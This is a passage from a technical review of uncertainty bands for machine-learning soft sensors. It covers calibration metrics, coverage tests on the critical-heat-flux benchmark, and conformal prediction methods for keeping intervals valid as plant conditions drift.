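where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. If the error is 3 °C, a predicted standard deviation of 3 °C scores 1.8 °C, while 1 °C scores 2.4 °C and 9 °C scores 2.5 °C.

The next table applies all these checks to the illustrative sensor. In this example, the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the outlet temperature varies over the year with a standard deviation of 10 °C. The last row shows a "sensor" that always reports the yearly average.

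| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 95% band | Half-width | Calibration area | Log-likelihood loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C (correct) | 95% | 5.9 °C | 0 | 1.60 | 1.69 °C |
| 1.5 °C (half) | 67% | 2.9 °C | 0.10 | 2.41 | 1.83 °C |
| 6 °C (double) | 99.99% | 11.8 °C | 0.10 | 1.92 | 1.97 °C |
| 10 °C, yearly average | 95% | 19.6 °C | 0 | 2.80 | 5.64 °C |

### Why one check is not enough

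The yearly average passes both the coverage test and the calibration test, but it gives the operator no information about the present. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a similar case of a forecaster who gives the same probability of rain every day and matches the average number of rainy days. Judging by width alone would be worse, because it would favour the band with 67% coverage.

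A band half as wide as it should be has the same calibration area as one twice as wide as it should be, so the developer has to look at the curve to tell them apart. Even a small area can mean that the band is much too narrow. Furlong and colleagues considered areas of 0.068 and 0.077 good in their hybrid dryout study. If the curves plot signed errors, and those errors are normal with zero mean, these areas mean that the predicted standard deviations are 36% and 40% too small. The 95% bands would then cover only 79% and 76% of measurements.

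The miscalibration area is especially insensitive to rare large errors. Suppose a model's predicted distribution is correct in 95% of cases, and in the other 5% the true value lies far outside it, above as often as below. The area is only 0.0125, but the 95% band misses 9.8% of values instead of 5%, and the 99% band misses 6% instead of 1%. The area can also be large when the spread is right, for example because the errors are skewed. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) advises against relying on the area because it mixes the size of the uncertainty with the shape of the distribution.

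A proper score combines accuracy and spread in one number, so it doesn't show which of them is at fault. Suppose a second sensor has smaller errors, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, but states 1 °C. Its CRPS is 1.22 °C, better than the 1.69 °C of the first sensor, whose stated spread is correct, even though the second sensor's 95% band covers only 67% of values. The log-likelihood loss favours the first sensor, at 1.60 against 2.00, because it penalises overconfidence more heavily. With a stated standard deviation of 1 °C, an error of 10 °C has a CRPS of 9.4 °C but a log-likelihood loss of 50. This heavy penalty suits a safety application, but it also lets one faulty laboratory value dominate the average.

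For methods that give only an interval, the developer can use the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the true value falls outside. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval, so a miss by 1 °C adds as much to the score as 40 °C of extra width.

In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared 13 measures on 26 datasets and found that they frequently disagreed about the same result. Two of the measures were the most dependable. The team warns that developers could pick whichever measure makes their model look best.

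The expected normalised calibration error groups test cases by predicted standard deviation and compares that prediction with the actual error in each group. If a group has a typical predicted standard deviation of 3 °C and a root-mean-square error of 4 °C, its calibration error is 1/3. The measure is useful for checking whether the uncertainty band is wider where errors are larger.

The case for the other, the coverage width-based criterion, is weaker. It equals the average width as long as coverage reaches the target, and multiplies the width by a penalty when coverage falls short. With the usual setting, a band with 94.9% coverage scores twice as badly as an equally wide one with 95.0%, although chance alone can easily produce that difference in coverage. Because the penalty multiplies the width, an interval of zero width gets a perfect score, the same flaw that Pearce and colleagues removed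 from their training loss.

A developer should therefore report coverage, width, the calibration curve itself and a proper score, and choose them before seeing the results.

### How many test points a verdict needs

Suppose 10 of 100 independent test values lie outside their 95% bands. If the true coverage is 95%, the chance of ten or more misses is

$$\sum_{i=10}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\,0.05^i\,0.95^{100-i} \approx 0.028$$

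If the stated confidence were correct, such a result would occur only about 3% of the time, so it is good evidence that the band is too narrow. Seven or more misses would occur 23% of the time, so that would be weak evidence.

The test is less reliable at catching a band whose coverage is too low. If the developer rejects any band with ten or more misses in 100, a band with a true coverage of only 90% still passes 45% of the time. In about 6% of tests, it has five misses or fewer and appears to meet the 95% target. With 1,000 independent points instead of 100, the standard error of the measured coverage for a true 95% band falls from 2.2 to 0.7 percentage points, and a band with 90% coverage has practically no chance of showing 95%. For correlated plant records, the precision depends on the effective sample size, which can be far smaller than the number of rows.

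### Testing by regime

Engineers usually assume that a model predicts about equally well throughout its permitted range. Kaizer (2015) deliberately put a region of unsafe predictions into a critical-heat-flux model to test whether the usual checks would detect it, and found that they could miss it.

The simplest remedy is to measure coverage separately in each regime, but small groups produce false alarms. Suppose true coverage is 95% everywhere and the developer divides 1,000 test points into 20 groups of 50. Each group has a 3.8% chance of showing 88% coverage or less, and there is a 54% chance that at least one group will. The developer should fix a few groups in advance on physical grounds, such as full power, part load and start-up, and collect enough cases in each. A developer who finds a weak group by searching should confirm it on new data.

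Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, describe two ways to search without choosing groups first. An existing method looks at many slices through the input space and reports the slice with the lowest coverage. With too few test points, it makes even a correct band look bad. The team proposes training a classifier instead:

1. Label each test case as a hit or a miss.
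2. Train a classifier on some of the cases to predict the probability of a hit from the model's inputs.
3. On the remaining cases, compare its score with that of a constant prediction of 95%.
4. Rotate the cases so that each one is scored by a classifier that has not seen it.

If coverage is 95% at every input, no classifier can beat the constant on average, so if one does, coverage is wrong somewhere. With a suitable score, the improvement estimates the average distance between coverage and 95%. For a sensor that spends three-quarters of its time at full power with 98% coverage and one-quarter at part load with 88%, that distance is 4 percentage points. An imperfect classifier tends to underestimate it, so a result near zero doesn't prove that coverage is 95% everywhere. With 100 test points, there are only about five misses to learn from, and a classifier will probably find nothing. On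 plant data, the rotation should keep blocks of time together, as in any other test.

### Testing near the limit

The uncertainty band matters most when the estimate is close to the operating limit, and a plant that runs well has few test cases there. If a laboratory supplies 365 results a year and the plant spends 2% of its time near the limit, about seven of those results will be relevant. Even if the upper bound holds in all seven, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that its coverage there is at least 65%. Showing 95% coverage with the same confidence would take 59 such cases without a miss, so the developer may need deliberate tests or a test rig.

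The developer should select these cases by the estimate, which is known in service, rather than by the true value. Suppose the illustrative sensor's estimates vary around 530 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the true temperature differs from each estimate by an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 3 °C. A band of ±5.9 °C then has 95% coverage at every estimate. But when the true temperature is 540 °C, it lies above the band in 17% of cases, because high true temperatures are more likely when the error is positive. Grouping by the true value would therefore make a correct band look too narrow. It would, however, show how often the sensor fails to reveal a dangerous temperature, which matters for alarms.

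### The critical-heat-flux database

Critical heat flux is the best public test of these methods because many groups have worked on the same measurements. The benchmark specification by Le Corre and colleagues lists 24,579 points from 59 named sources and one group of unknown origin, so some papers count 60 sources. The tubes are 2 to 16 mm wide and between 5 cm and 20 m long, and pressures range from atmospheric to 200 times that. Experimenters detected the boiling crisis in different ways, including by eye, with thermocouples, from changes in the tube's electrical resistance and by letting the tube burn out.

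The three largest sources supply 43% of the points, while one supplies a single point. A model can therefore have good coverage over the whole database but poor coverage for many of the smaller experiments.

Cazzola and colleagues removed 1,707 data points before training and kept 22,872. They removed cases in which the water entered the tube at or above its boiling point, where unstable flow can distort the result. They also removed three entire sources, which accounted for 1,551 of the deleted points, for reasons that included values read off scatter plots and very short tubes. The filtering is defensible, but the resulting bands describe the cleaner data and would probably be too narrow for the full database.

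The choice of inputs can ruin any test on this database. Outlet quality expresses the energy of the water leaving the tube as a steam fraction, and is negative if the water is still below its boiling point. Nobody measured it directly. The compilers calculated it from the measured critical heat flux with a heat balance, which anyone can solve in reverse:

$$q = \frac{G D}{4 L}\,\big(\Delta h_{\text{in}} + X\,h_{fg}\big)$$

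$q$ is the critical heat flux, $G$ the mass flow per unit area, $D$ the tube diameter, $L$ the heated length and $X$ the outlet quality. $\Delta h_{\text{in}}$ is the heat needed to bring the incoming water to its boiling point, and $h_{fg}$ is the heat needed to evaporate it.

The second entry in the database has a tube 4 mm in diameter and 0.396 m long, a flow of 142.7 kg/m²s, an outlet quality of 0.79 and a $\Delta h_{\text{in}}$ of 317 kJ/kg. At its pressure of 100 kPa, $h_{fg}$ is about 2,257 kJ/kg. The formula gives 757 kW/m², which is exactly the listed measurement. A network given all these inputs could learn the formula and reproduce the flux without learning anything about boiling. Its band would be narrow and have excellent coverage on every test set drawn from the database, so none of the checks above would expose the problem.

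The specification therefore tells participants who use outlet quality to leave out at least one other quantity in the heat balance. The organisers also removed the inlet temperature and $\Delta h_{\text{in}}$ from the blind test data, and warned about heated length, which correlates with the critical flux in the database but has no plausible physical effect in long tubes. Nearly all entrants used heated length anyway. If the correlation exists only because of which tubes the experimenters happened to build, testing on data from the same experiments can't show that.

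### The international benchmark

For the first phase, the organisers held back 560 measurements from four other datasets. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, sorted these by whether they fell inside the smallest convex region that encloses the training data. This test is stricter than checking each input's range separately, but it still counts points in a gap in the middle of the data as inside.

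For blind points inside the training range, the best models' errors were between a third and a half of the lookup table's. Accuracy fell for the 219 points from tubes wider than 16 mm, but the best models' errors were still about half the table's. Another 34 points had faster flow than any in the training data, and the table doesn't cover flow that fast. Models built from decision trees generally did better than neural networks, even outside the training range.

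The first phase of the benchmark scored only single-value predictions, using the mean and spread of the ratio of predicted to measured flux and three kinds of average error. Several entries were ensembles or Bayesian models that could have supplied error bands, but the benchmark did not test error bands.

The second phase does cover uncertainty. OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lists three goals for it: methods that quantify both data and model uncertainty, transfer of models from simple to more complex channels, and explanations of how the models reach their results. The phase began in May 2026. For its first part, the schedule sets draft specifications for November 2026, final specifications for March 2027 and entries for September 2027, so coverage results from the benchmark are unlikely before late 2027. The full report on the first phase is due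 at the end of 2026.

The first part of the new phase uses ring-shaped channels, with 2,215 measurements from 16 sources, and tubes with uneven heating. Rod bundles, the geometry that reactors use, come later. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* compiles 1,539 tests, 888 of them with uneven heating, and gives an idea of how hard the transfer will be. In a preliminary trial, a neural network trained on evenly heated tubes predicted other evenly heated tubes well but unevenly heated ones much worse. The lookup table's error rose from about 20% to 36%, even with a correction for the heating profile. An uncertainty band calibrated on even heating would probably also fail on uneven heating.

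Test data can easily overlap with training data. Of the compilation's 651 evenly heated cases, 187 are or may already be in the main database, so the team supplies a version without them. The compilation's files still contain some identical or nearly identical records, which developers need to keep in the same subset when they split the data.

### The French comparison

Until the second phase's results appear, Cazzola and colleagues' February 2026 study is one of the broadest comparisons of error bands for critical heat flux. They used 80% of the filtered points for training, 10% for validation and 10%, or about 2,290 points, for testing. They split the points randomly within each source, so the test measures coverage for new points from experiments already in the training data, not for new experiments.

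All the models use flow, pressure, diameter, heated length and outlet quality as inputs, and all the bands have a nominal coverage of 95%. Widths in the table are averages over the whole filtered dataset, as a percentage of the predicted flux. The last column rescales each band to 95% test coverage, using a rough calculation from the published figures that assumes normally distributed errors.

| Method | Error (RMS) | Mean half-width | Test coverage | Coverage of all data | Half-width at 95% |
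|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 10.1% | 31.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 34% |
| Conformal, adaptive width | 10.1% | 22.8% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 21% |
| Variance-predicting network | 10.8% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 19% |
| The same, built on the plain network | 10.3% | 39.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 29% |
| Quality-driven network | 10.1% | 19.2% below, 28.7% above | 96.0% | 97.8% | 23% |
| Bayesian network | 11.1% | 17.5% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 17% |

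The Bayesian network has the narrowest band and the coverage closest to the target, but the largest error. Coverage differences of less than about one percentage point may be due to chance, since the standard error for this test set is about 0.5 points.

The comparison somewhat favors the variance-predicting and Bayesian networks over the constant conformal band. The team discarded variance-predicting networks that failed to reach 95% coverage at evaluation and selected the Bayesian network partly by its coverage on validation data, but made no such selection for the conformal band.

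The constant band also looks worse because the study measures width as a percentage of the flux. The band's half-width is 302 kW/m² everywhere, which is 60% of a flux of 500 kW/m² but 6% of a flux of 5,000 kW/m². A conformal band with a constant percentage width would have been a simple alternative, and it needs no second network. The base network's error is 10.1%, so if its percentage errors are roughly normal, a band of about ±20% would cover 95% of them. That is close to the widths of the trained methods. Much of their advantage over the constant band may therefore come from scaling the width with the flux. Comparing them with a constant-percentage band would settle this, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

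None of the coverage figures separates misses below the band, which are the dangerous ones in a reactor, from misses above it. Only the quality-driven network can set the lower bound independently, and a one-sided test would show whether its narrower lower side is justified. One version of that method had a more basic fault, with its upper bound below its own central prediction in 598 cases (2.6%).

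### Why the constant band fell short

The constant band's inability to adapt to changing conditions doesn't explain why it missed the 95% target for marginal coverage, although Cazzola and colleagues say it does. For any set of errors, some constant width covers 95% of them, and conformal prediction finds that width on average. A band that can't adapt covers too much in one regime and too little in another, but this doesn't lower the overall average.

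Coverage of 93.1% is about four standard errors below 95%, too far for chance in the test set to explain, but chance in the calibration set might explain it. With 300 calibration points, the band's true coverage follows a Beta(286, 15) distribution, so it is 93.1% or lower for about 7% of calibration sets. The adaptive band covered 96.9%, and by the same calculation, coverage at least that high has a probability of about 5%. The two results are about equally unusual, and neither shows that adapting raises average coverage.

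Another possible cause is that the network was trained on the calibration points, which the team took from the training set. The team describes a method in which the network is trained without these points, but it applied conformal prediction to a network it had already trained and doesn't report retraining it. Calibrating on points used in training would make the band too narrow, and the figures for the constant band are consistent with this. If the validation points behave like the test points, the band covers about 95.6% of the training points, which is roughly what calibrating on them would produce.

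The adaptive band fits this explanation less well. By the same reasoning, it covers about 99% of the training points, but a band calibrated on those points should cover about 95% of them. The higher coverage is easier to explain if the network had not been trained on the calibration points and the draw of those points happened to give a wide band.

The team also drew 100 calibration points at random from the dataset 10,000 times and measured coverage on test data each time. The results had the expected spread but were centred below 95%. Unlucky draws would average out over so many repetitions, so they don't explain the low coverage. The most likely cause is reuse of training points for calibration, since most of the dataset is training data and the network was almost certainly not retrained for each draw. An unrepresentative test set might also contribute. Calibrating on the validation set,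 which was used only to choose the network's design and decide when to stop training, would have largely avoided the problem.

### Wide bands between the two boiling regimes

In all the methods with variable width, outlet quality was the only input clearly related to the relative width of the band. Departure from nucleate boiling usually occurs at low quality and dryout at high quality. The bands are widest in the transition between them, at qualities from 0.25 to 0.5. The Bayesian network's half-width is about 5% to 30% at lower qualities and reaches 60% in the transition. The adaptive conformal band is mostly below 50% at lower qualities and exceeds 100% in parts of the transition.

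There are good physical reasons for this. Either mechanism may cause the crisis in the transition range, and similar conditions can lead to different results. The benchmark specification also notes a steep drop in critical flux near a quality of 0.4 in one set of measurements. On a steep curve, a small error in quality causes a large error in flux. If the flux halves as quality rises by 0.1, an error of 0.02 in quality shifts the flux by about 10% of its starting value.

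Cazzola and colleagues conclude that the variability is intrinsic to the physics, because their Bayesian network estimates a standard deviation of 8.6% for data uncertainty and only 2.2% for model uncertainty. But data uncertainty depends on which inputs the network receives. When Pedroni replaced outlet quality with inlet temperature, the error of ordinary networks fell by more than half, so much of the apparent randomness may come from this choice of inputs. Variance-predicting networks can also predict large data uncertainty where the function is merely hard to fit, which is likely at a steep transition. The conformal band gives the physical explanation some support, since it has the same peak and its base network was never trained on the likelihood loss. However, its width reflects both real scatter and poor fit, so it can't separate them.

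A band that widens in the right place may still be too narrow or too wide there. The study plots width against quality but doesn't report coverage for each range of quality. That coverage could be estimated from the test data, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points for a range containing 400 test points. Coverage seems uneven, because the few measurements outside the variance-predicting network's band are mostly at low predicted flux. The team suspects that the band is too narrow there and too wide at high flux. Misses at low flux are especially concerning because a low critical flux leaves less room for the actual flux.

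### Scores that include the training data

The study also ranks the methods with three scores computed on the full dataset, 80% of which is training data. "Informativeness" is 100% minus the relative half-width. "Calibration" is 100% when the measurement equals the prediction and falls linearly to zero at the edge of the band. The third score is an average of the two that is low if either is low. Including the training data probably inflates the calibration score, especially for networks that overfit. The coverage figures show this effect, since every method has higher coverage on the full dataset than on the test set, by up to 2.3 percentage points.

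Another weakness of the combined score is that the correct band doesn't necessarily score highest. The Bayesian network and the adaptive conformal band both score 72.5%, although the Bayesian band is narrower and its coverage is closer to 95%.

The team calls its models well calibrated because an area measure is about 0.006 or less. This measure compares the overall distribution of predicted fluxes with that of measured fluxes, so a low value is evidence that the predictions have a realistic range. It doesn't test the uncertainty bands, and would stay the same if every band were half as wide. The team reports a similarly low value for the plain network, which predicts no spread.

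## Keeping intervals valid while the plant changes

Coverage tests and conformal guarantees apply only while the plant behaves as it did when the data were collected. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, note that soft sensors pass validation and then slowly drift from the real process. New sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days, during which the biased estimates can affect control, alarms and scheduling.

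### What breaks a band

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the estimated quantity changes. Engineers can detect data drift from the plant's ordinary readings, but they usually need measurements of the estimated quantity to detect concept drift.

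| Cause | What changes | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling | Deposits resist heat or flow | Errors of one sign that grow slowly and shrink after cleaning |
| Fuel burnup | Fuel composition and power distribution | Errors that follow the time since refuelling |
| Catalyst ageing | Less conversion at the same temperature | Errors of one sign, and rising temperatures as operators compensate |
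| New feedstock | Properties that no input measures | A jump in the errors at the changeover, sometimes with a jump in the inputs |
| Drifting input instrument | The reading, but not the plant | One reading departs from the value that the others imply |
| Operation outside the training range | The inputs or their combination | Inputs far from every training case |
| Control based on the estimate | The plant follows the sensor's errors | A steady estimate while valves and flows leave their usual positions |

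In the illustrative sensor example, suppose the coolant warms by 150 °C in the hot channel. If the flow meter drifts until it reads 2% high, the estimated outlet temperature is about 3 °C too low. If the estimate also has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 °C, this bias reduces coverage of the ±5.9 °C band from 95% to 83%, and in nearly all the misses the true temperature is above the band.

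The drift is harder to notice if a controller acts on the estimate. The controller holds the displayed temperature at 541 °C while the coolant is at 544 °C, so the trend on the screen stays flat. Intervention also removes evidence, because if operators cut power whenever the interval reaches 550 °C, the record will contain few cases that show whether the interval was correct at that temperature.

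Gao and colleagues, most of them at the chemicals company Merck, had records of about 1,200 batches of a formulated chemical made over five years. In that period, a supplier moved production of one raw material to another site, which affected about 30% of the batches. When the team reduced the raw-material measurements to two principal components, the batches before and after the move formed two clusters with very little overlap. The distribution also drifted more slowly, shifting and rotating from one block of about 100 batches to the next. A model the team never retrained made many errors larger than the range between the product's control limits.

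### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a feedback rule that widens the band after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. The developer replaces the fixed error rate of 0.05 in the conformal formula with a working rate $a_t$ and updates it whenever a true value arrives:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g\,(0.05 - m_t)$$

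Here $m_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and $g$ is the step size. With $g = 0.01$, a miss moves the working rate from 0.05 to 0.0405, and a hit moves it to 0.0505. Nineteen hits cancel one miss, which is the right ratio for 95% coverage. With the illustrative sensor's 199 calibration errors, a single miss moves the threshold from the 190th smallest error to the 192nd. After five misses in a row, the working rate is 0.0025 and the threshold would have to be the 200th smallest of 199 errors, so the band becomes infinitely wide.

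The guarantee follows from that last property. Once the working rate is negative, the band covers everything, so the next result must be a hit and the rate rises again. Similarly, a rate above 1 gives an empty band and a certain miss. The rate therefore never moves more than $g$ outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up all the updates over $T$ true values then gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - 0.05\right| \le \frac{0.95 + g}{g\,T} = \frac{96}{T} \quad\text{for } g = 0.01$$

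This bound holds for any sequence of data, however the plant changes, but it is loose when labels are scarce. A laboratory that analyses three samples a day supplies 1,095 in a year, and the average miss rate over that year can still be as high as 13.8% under the bound. Bringing the bound within one percentage point of the target takes 9,600 samples, or almost nine years.

The rule also does not guarantee coverage at any particular moment. A soft sensor whose intervals contain every value during steady running and none during transients has 95% long-run coverage if transients take up 5% of the time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* therefore describes long-run coverage as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

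Recovery from a sudden change can be slow. Suppose normally distributed errors grow by about half overnight, so that coverage falls from 95% to 80%. With $g = 0.01$ and a large calibration set, the rule needs on average about 44 samples to bring coverage back to 91%, or about two weeks at three samples a day. Raising $g$ to 0.05 would cut that to about nine samples. However, a single ordinary miss would then lower the working rate from 0.05 to 0.0025, which would make the band infinite with 199 calibration errors.

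Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of share prices, with a 90% coverage target and a step size of 0.005. Coverage strayed far from the target for some shares when the error rate was fixed, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, but stayed close to it under the adaptive rule. They measured coverage over two-year windows, so the result doesn't show how well the rule works in the first weeks of a crisis.

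### Sliding windows and other time-series variants

Another approach is to calibrate only on recent errors. Diniz, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Operational Safety with Conformal Prediction in Soft Sensors*, did this for a soft sensor at a copper plant run by Vale. The sensor is a regression formula, already running in the plant's controller, that estimates the flow of ore on a conveyor from the current drawn by the belt's motor. A scale measures the flow directly, but it sits on the next belt, and the delay makes automatic control difficult. The team added the prediction intervals in a simulation on a laptop, using one day of readings taken one second apart.

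With a 95% target, intervals based on the last 40 errors covered 84.9% of values, and those based on the last 100 covered 95.3%. The average width rose only from 244 to 287 tonnes per hour. Diniz and colleagues present this as a trade-off between responsiveness and reliability, but window size alone doesn't explain the low coverage with 40 errors. If the errors were exchangeable, a window of 40 would give intervals that cover 39/41 of values, or 95.1%. The more likely cause is that errors one second apart are similar, so 40 seconds of data is too little to estimate how large the errors will be a minute later.

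The test was also easier than real service. The team shifted the two signals to remove the delay between the belts, and the window, as published, includes the error at the current moment. In service, that error can't be calculated until the ore reaches the scale, so the window would contain older errors and coverage would probably be lower.

Newer methods try to adapt faster:

- Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use a drift detector to decide when to update the calibration set. They study both abrupt and smooth changes, but assume independent data, which plant readings seldom are.
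- *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) recalculates past predictions as new data arrive, so that all the errors reflect the current model. It reports bands up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods.
- Sun, Pfahringer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive approaches towards fully incremental prediction interval for data stream regression*, adjust the width directly from observed coverage, for data streams in which the model typically processes each case only once.

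*Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares two time-series methods on simulated predator and prey populations. The first, which uses a feedback rule from industrial PID controllers, gave very wide bands at the start, when the model had little data and predicted badly. The second, which uses an ensemble, changed its band widths more gradually, and its coverage oscillated slightly around the target. The second method's bands are easier to use on a plant display, but the first method reacts more strongly when the model is wrong.

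### How long scarce labels delay detection

All of these methods need true values, and so does the simplest alarm for a failing band, which counts recent misses. Suppose a laboratory analyses three samples a day and engineers investigate if five or more of 30 samples fall outside their 95% bands. If coverage is still 95% and the results are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

$$\sum_{i=5}^{30}\binom{30}{i}\,0.05^i\,0.95^{30-i} \approx 0.016$$

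If coverage has fallen to 80%, the rule detects it about 74% of the time, but only after ten days of samples, or a month at one sample a day. A fall to 90% triggers the rule only 18% of the time. With a 1.6% chance of a false alarm in each ten-day block, a plant that checks 36 separate blocks in a year has a 43% chance of at least one. Checking the latest 30 samples after every new result would find problems sooner but would also raise more false alarms.

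Counting misses discards most of the information in each error. Averaging the signed errors detects a bias much faster. For the illustrative sensor, a bias of about 3.4 °C reduces coverage to 80%. The average of eight errors has a standard deviation of 3/√8 = 1.06 °C, so an alarm that triggers when the average is more than 2.56 °C from zero has the same 1.6% chance of a false alarm per check. It detects the bias 77% of the time, in under three days instead of ten. Averaging doesn't detect errors that grow equally in both directions, so engineers should also track the spread of the errors.

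Extra samples shorten the delay, and operators can take them where the model is least certain. *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (2025) uses conformal intervals to choose measurements in a simulated water network, but does not test the method with drifting sensors. Samples chosen this way over-represent difficult cases, so operators should still take some at regular times to measure the intervals' overall coverage.

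Some quantities, such as the temperature in a reactor's hot channel, cannot be sampled, so none of the methods above can correct their bands in service.

### Checks that need no labels

The inputs are always available, so engineers can at least check whether they still resemble the training data. The check needs to cover how the inputs vary together, because a faulty reading can stay within its own training range. Suppose two flow meters each have a standard deviation of 5%, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.5%. If one meter drifts 2% high, both readings are still ordinary on their own, but the difference between them has shifted by four standard deviations.

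The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account:

$$d(x)^2 = (x-\bar x)^\top S^{-1}(x-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the training inputs and $S$ is their covariance matrix. It works well when the training data form a single cloud. If they form several clusters, the distance to the nearest training cases is a better guide, because it also reveals gaps between the clusters.

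Reconstruction error is a related check. Principal component analysis or an autoencoder (a neural network trained to reproduce its own input) compresses the readings to a few numbers and then reconstructs them. A model that has learned that the two flow meters agree would compress readings of 100 and 102 to a single value, 101. Each reconstructed reading then differs from the original by 1, four times the usual mismatch. *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* (2019) notes that such methods can flag unfamiliar inputs but can't tell one fault from another. In the nuclear field, a student at NC State has combined an autoencoder with Monte Carlo dropout to detect anomalies in a liquid-sodium cold trap.

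Neither distance nor reconstruction error has a natural alarm limit. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, sets one with conformal p-values. The engineer computes an anomaly score for each of $n$ past readings from normal operation that the anomaly model didn't train on, and compares the new score with them. Counting the new score itself makes the false-alarm rate exact or slightly conservative:

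$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

If 3 of 199 past scores are at least as large as the new one, $p$ is $(3+1)/(199+1) = 0.02$. A single chart of $p$ over time replaces separate charts for dozens of instruments, and any point below a chosen limit raises an alarm.

The limit is the false-alarm rate per reading, so with a limit of 0.01 and one reading a minute, a healthy plant would average 14 false alarms a day. Most would come in clusters because neighbouring readings are alike. The traditional three-sigma rate of 0.27% still gives about four a day and requires at least 370 past scores. A plant would therefore have to test less often or require several low values in a row.

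Burger also proposes treating a sudden widening of the prediction interval, or "uncertainty spike", as an early warning. This works only if the predicted spread grows in unfamiliar conditions, and with dropout it sometimes doesn't. The demonstrations use simulated data, and Burger says the ideas still need validation in real factories.

An input check may raise an alarm in a new condition where the model is still accurate, and it won't detect a new feedstock that changes the product but none of the readings. A chart with no alarms therefore isn't evidence that the band still has 95% coverage.

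### Adjusting the band without new labels

If only the mix of operating conditions has changed, an engineer can correct the band from the inputs alone. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration error a weight equal to the ratio of new to old frequency for its inputs, then takes the weighted 95th percentile. For the illustrative sensor, 3 of the 150 full-power calibration errors and 6 of the 49 part-load ones exceeded the threshold of 2.6. If the plant starts to spend half its time at part load, the expected share of misses rises from 4.5% to

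$$0.5\times\tfrac{3}{150} + 0.5\times\tfrac{6}{49} \approx 7.1\%$$

and weighting raises the threshold to compensate. As Gibbs and Candès point out, the method requires that the true value still depends on the inputs in the same way and that the developer knows the weights or can estimate them very accurately. Fouling, ageing and instrument drift all violate the first condition.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, replaces that condition with the assumption that the instruments still respond in the same way to a given true value under given weather. For example, if a sensor gives 2 units of signal per unit of gas and its average signal rises by 2, the average concentration must have risen by 1. The method infers such changes from unlabelled readings and adjusts both the estimate and the band.

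Choi tested it on inexpensive air sensors that predict the carbon monoxide level measured by a reference analyser. The table shows the coverage after three changes of period, against a target of 90%. The last column shows the coverage after recalibrating the band with reference measurements from the new period.

| Change | No adjustment | Weighted by inputs | Stable-instrument method | With new labels |
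|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.4% | 89.2% |
| Spring to autumn | 75.1% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 89.9% |
| One spring to the next | 43.7% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 88.6% |

Both label-free corrections helped with the mild change but worsened coverage between spring and autumn. After a year, fewer than half the values fell inside any band set without new labels. The band set with new labels had to be about three times as wide. The dataset's documentation reports drift in the sensors themselves, which breaks the method's assumption, although Choi can't separate this from other possible causes. A drifting sensor and a real change in concentration can produce the same readings, so unlabelled data from that sensor alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

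The correction can also reduce coverage when conditions have not changed. In a calculation of this case with a weakly informative sensor and 2,000 unlabelled readings, estimating the new average and spread reduced coverage from 90% to 84%. More calibration data from the old period would not restore the lost coverage.

*Neural Conjugate Aggregation* trains without true values, using several sensors that measure the same quantity. It models each reading as the true value multiplied by a scale factor, plus an offset and noise, and learns all of these from how the sensors agree. Agreement alone can't determine the overall scale, since doubling every true value and halving every scale factor would give the same readings. The method therefore assumes that one chosen "anchor" sensor has no systematic error.

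To calibrate the band, the method draws artificial true values from its own model and measures how far they lie from its estimate, which is circular. On real air sensors placed side by side, the model's 90% bands covered about 81% of reference values before calibration, and calibrating with the artificial values barely changed their width. Calibrating with real reference values gave 90% coverage, but the bands were about four times as wide on average. Another version of the method compares the estimate with the corrected sensor readings, which can expose some faults in the model, but its bands covered too many values on some datasets and too few on others.

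On synthetic data, the error was 1.8 with the best sensor as anchor and 10.3 with the worst. A plant could use a recently calibrated instrument as the anchor, but if that instrument drifts, the estimate drifts with it and the band does not show it.

### Updating the model

Recalibration widens the interval around a deteriorating estimate, whereas retraining can improve the estimate. Gao and colleagues compared retraining schedules on the Merck data. Retraining every 100 batches helped only slightly. Retraining every five batches (about every week and a half) on the most recent 100 batches reduced the number of out-of-range errors by about 80%, and was the only schedule that brought coverage close to the 90% target. Retuning the model's settings each time added 40% to 60% to the training time and mainly helped with the largest errors, so the team recommends keeping the settings fixed.

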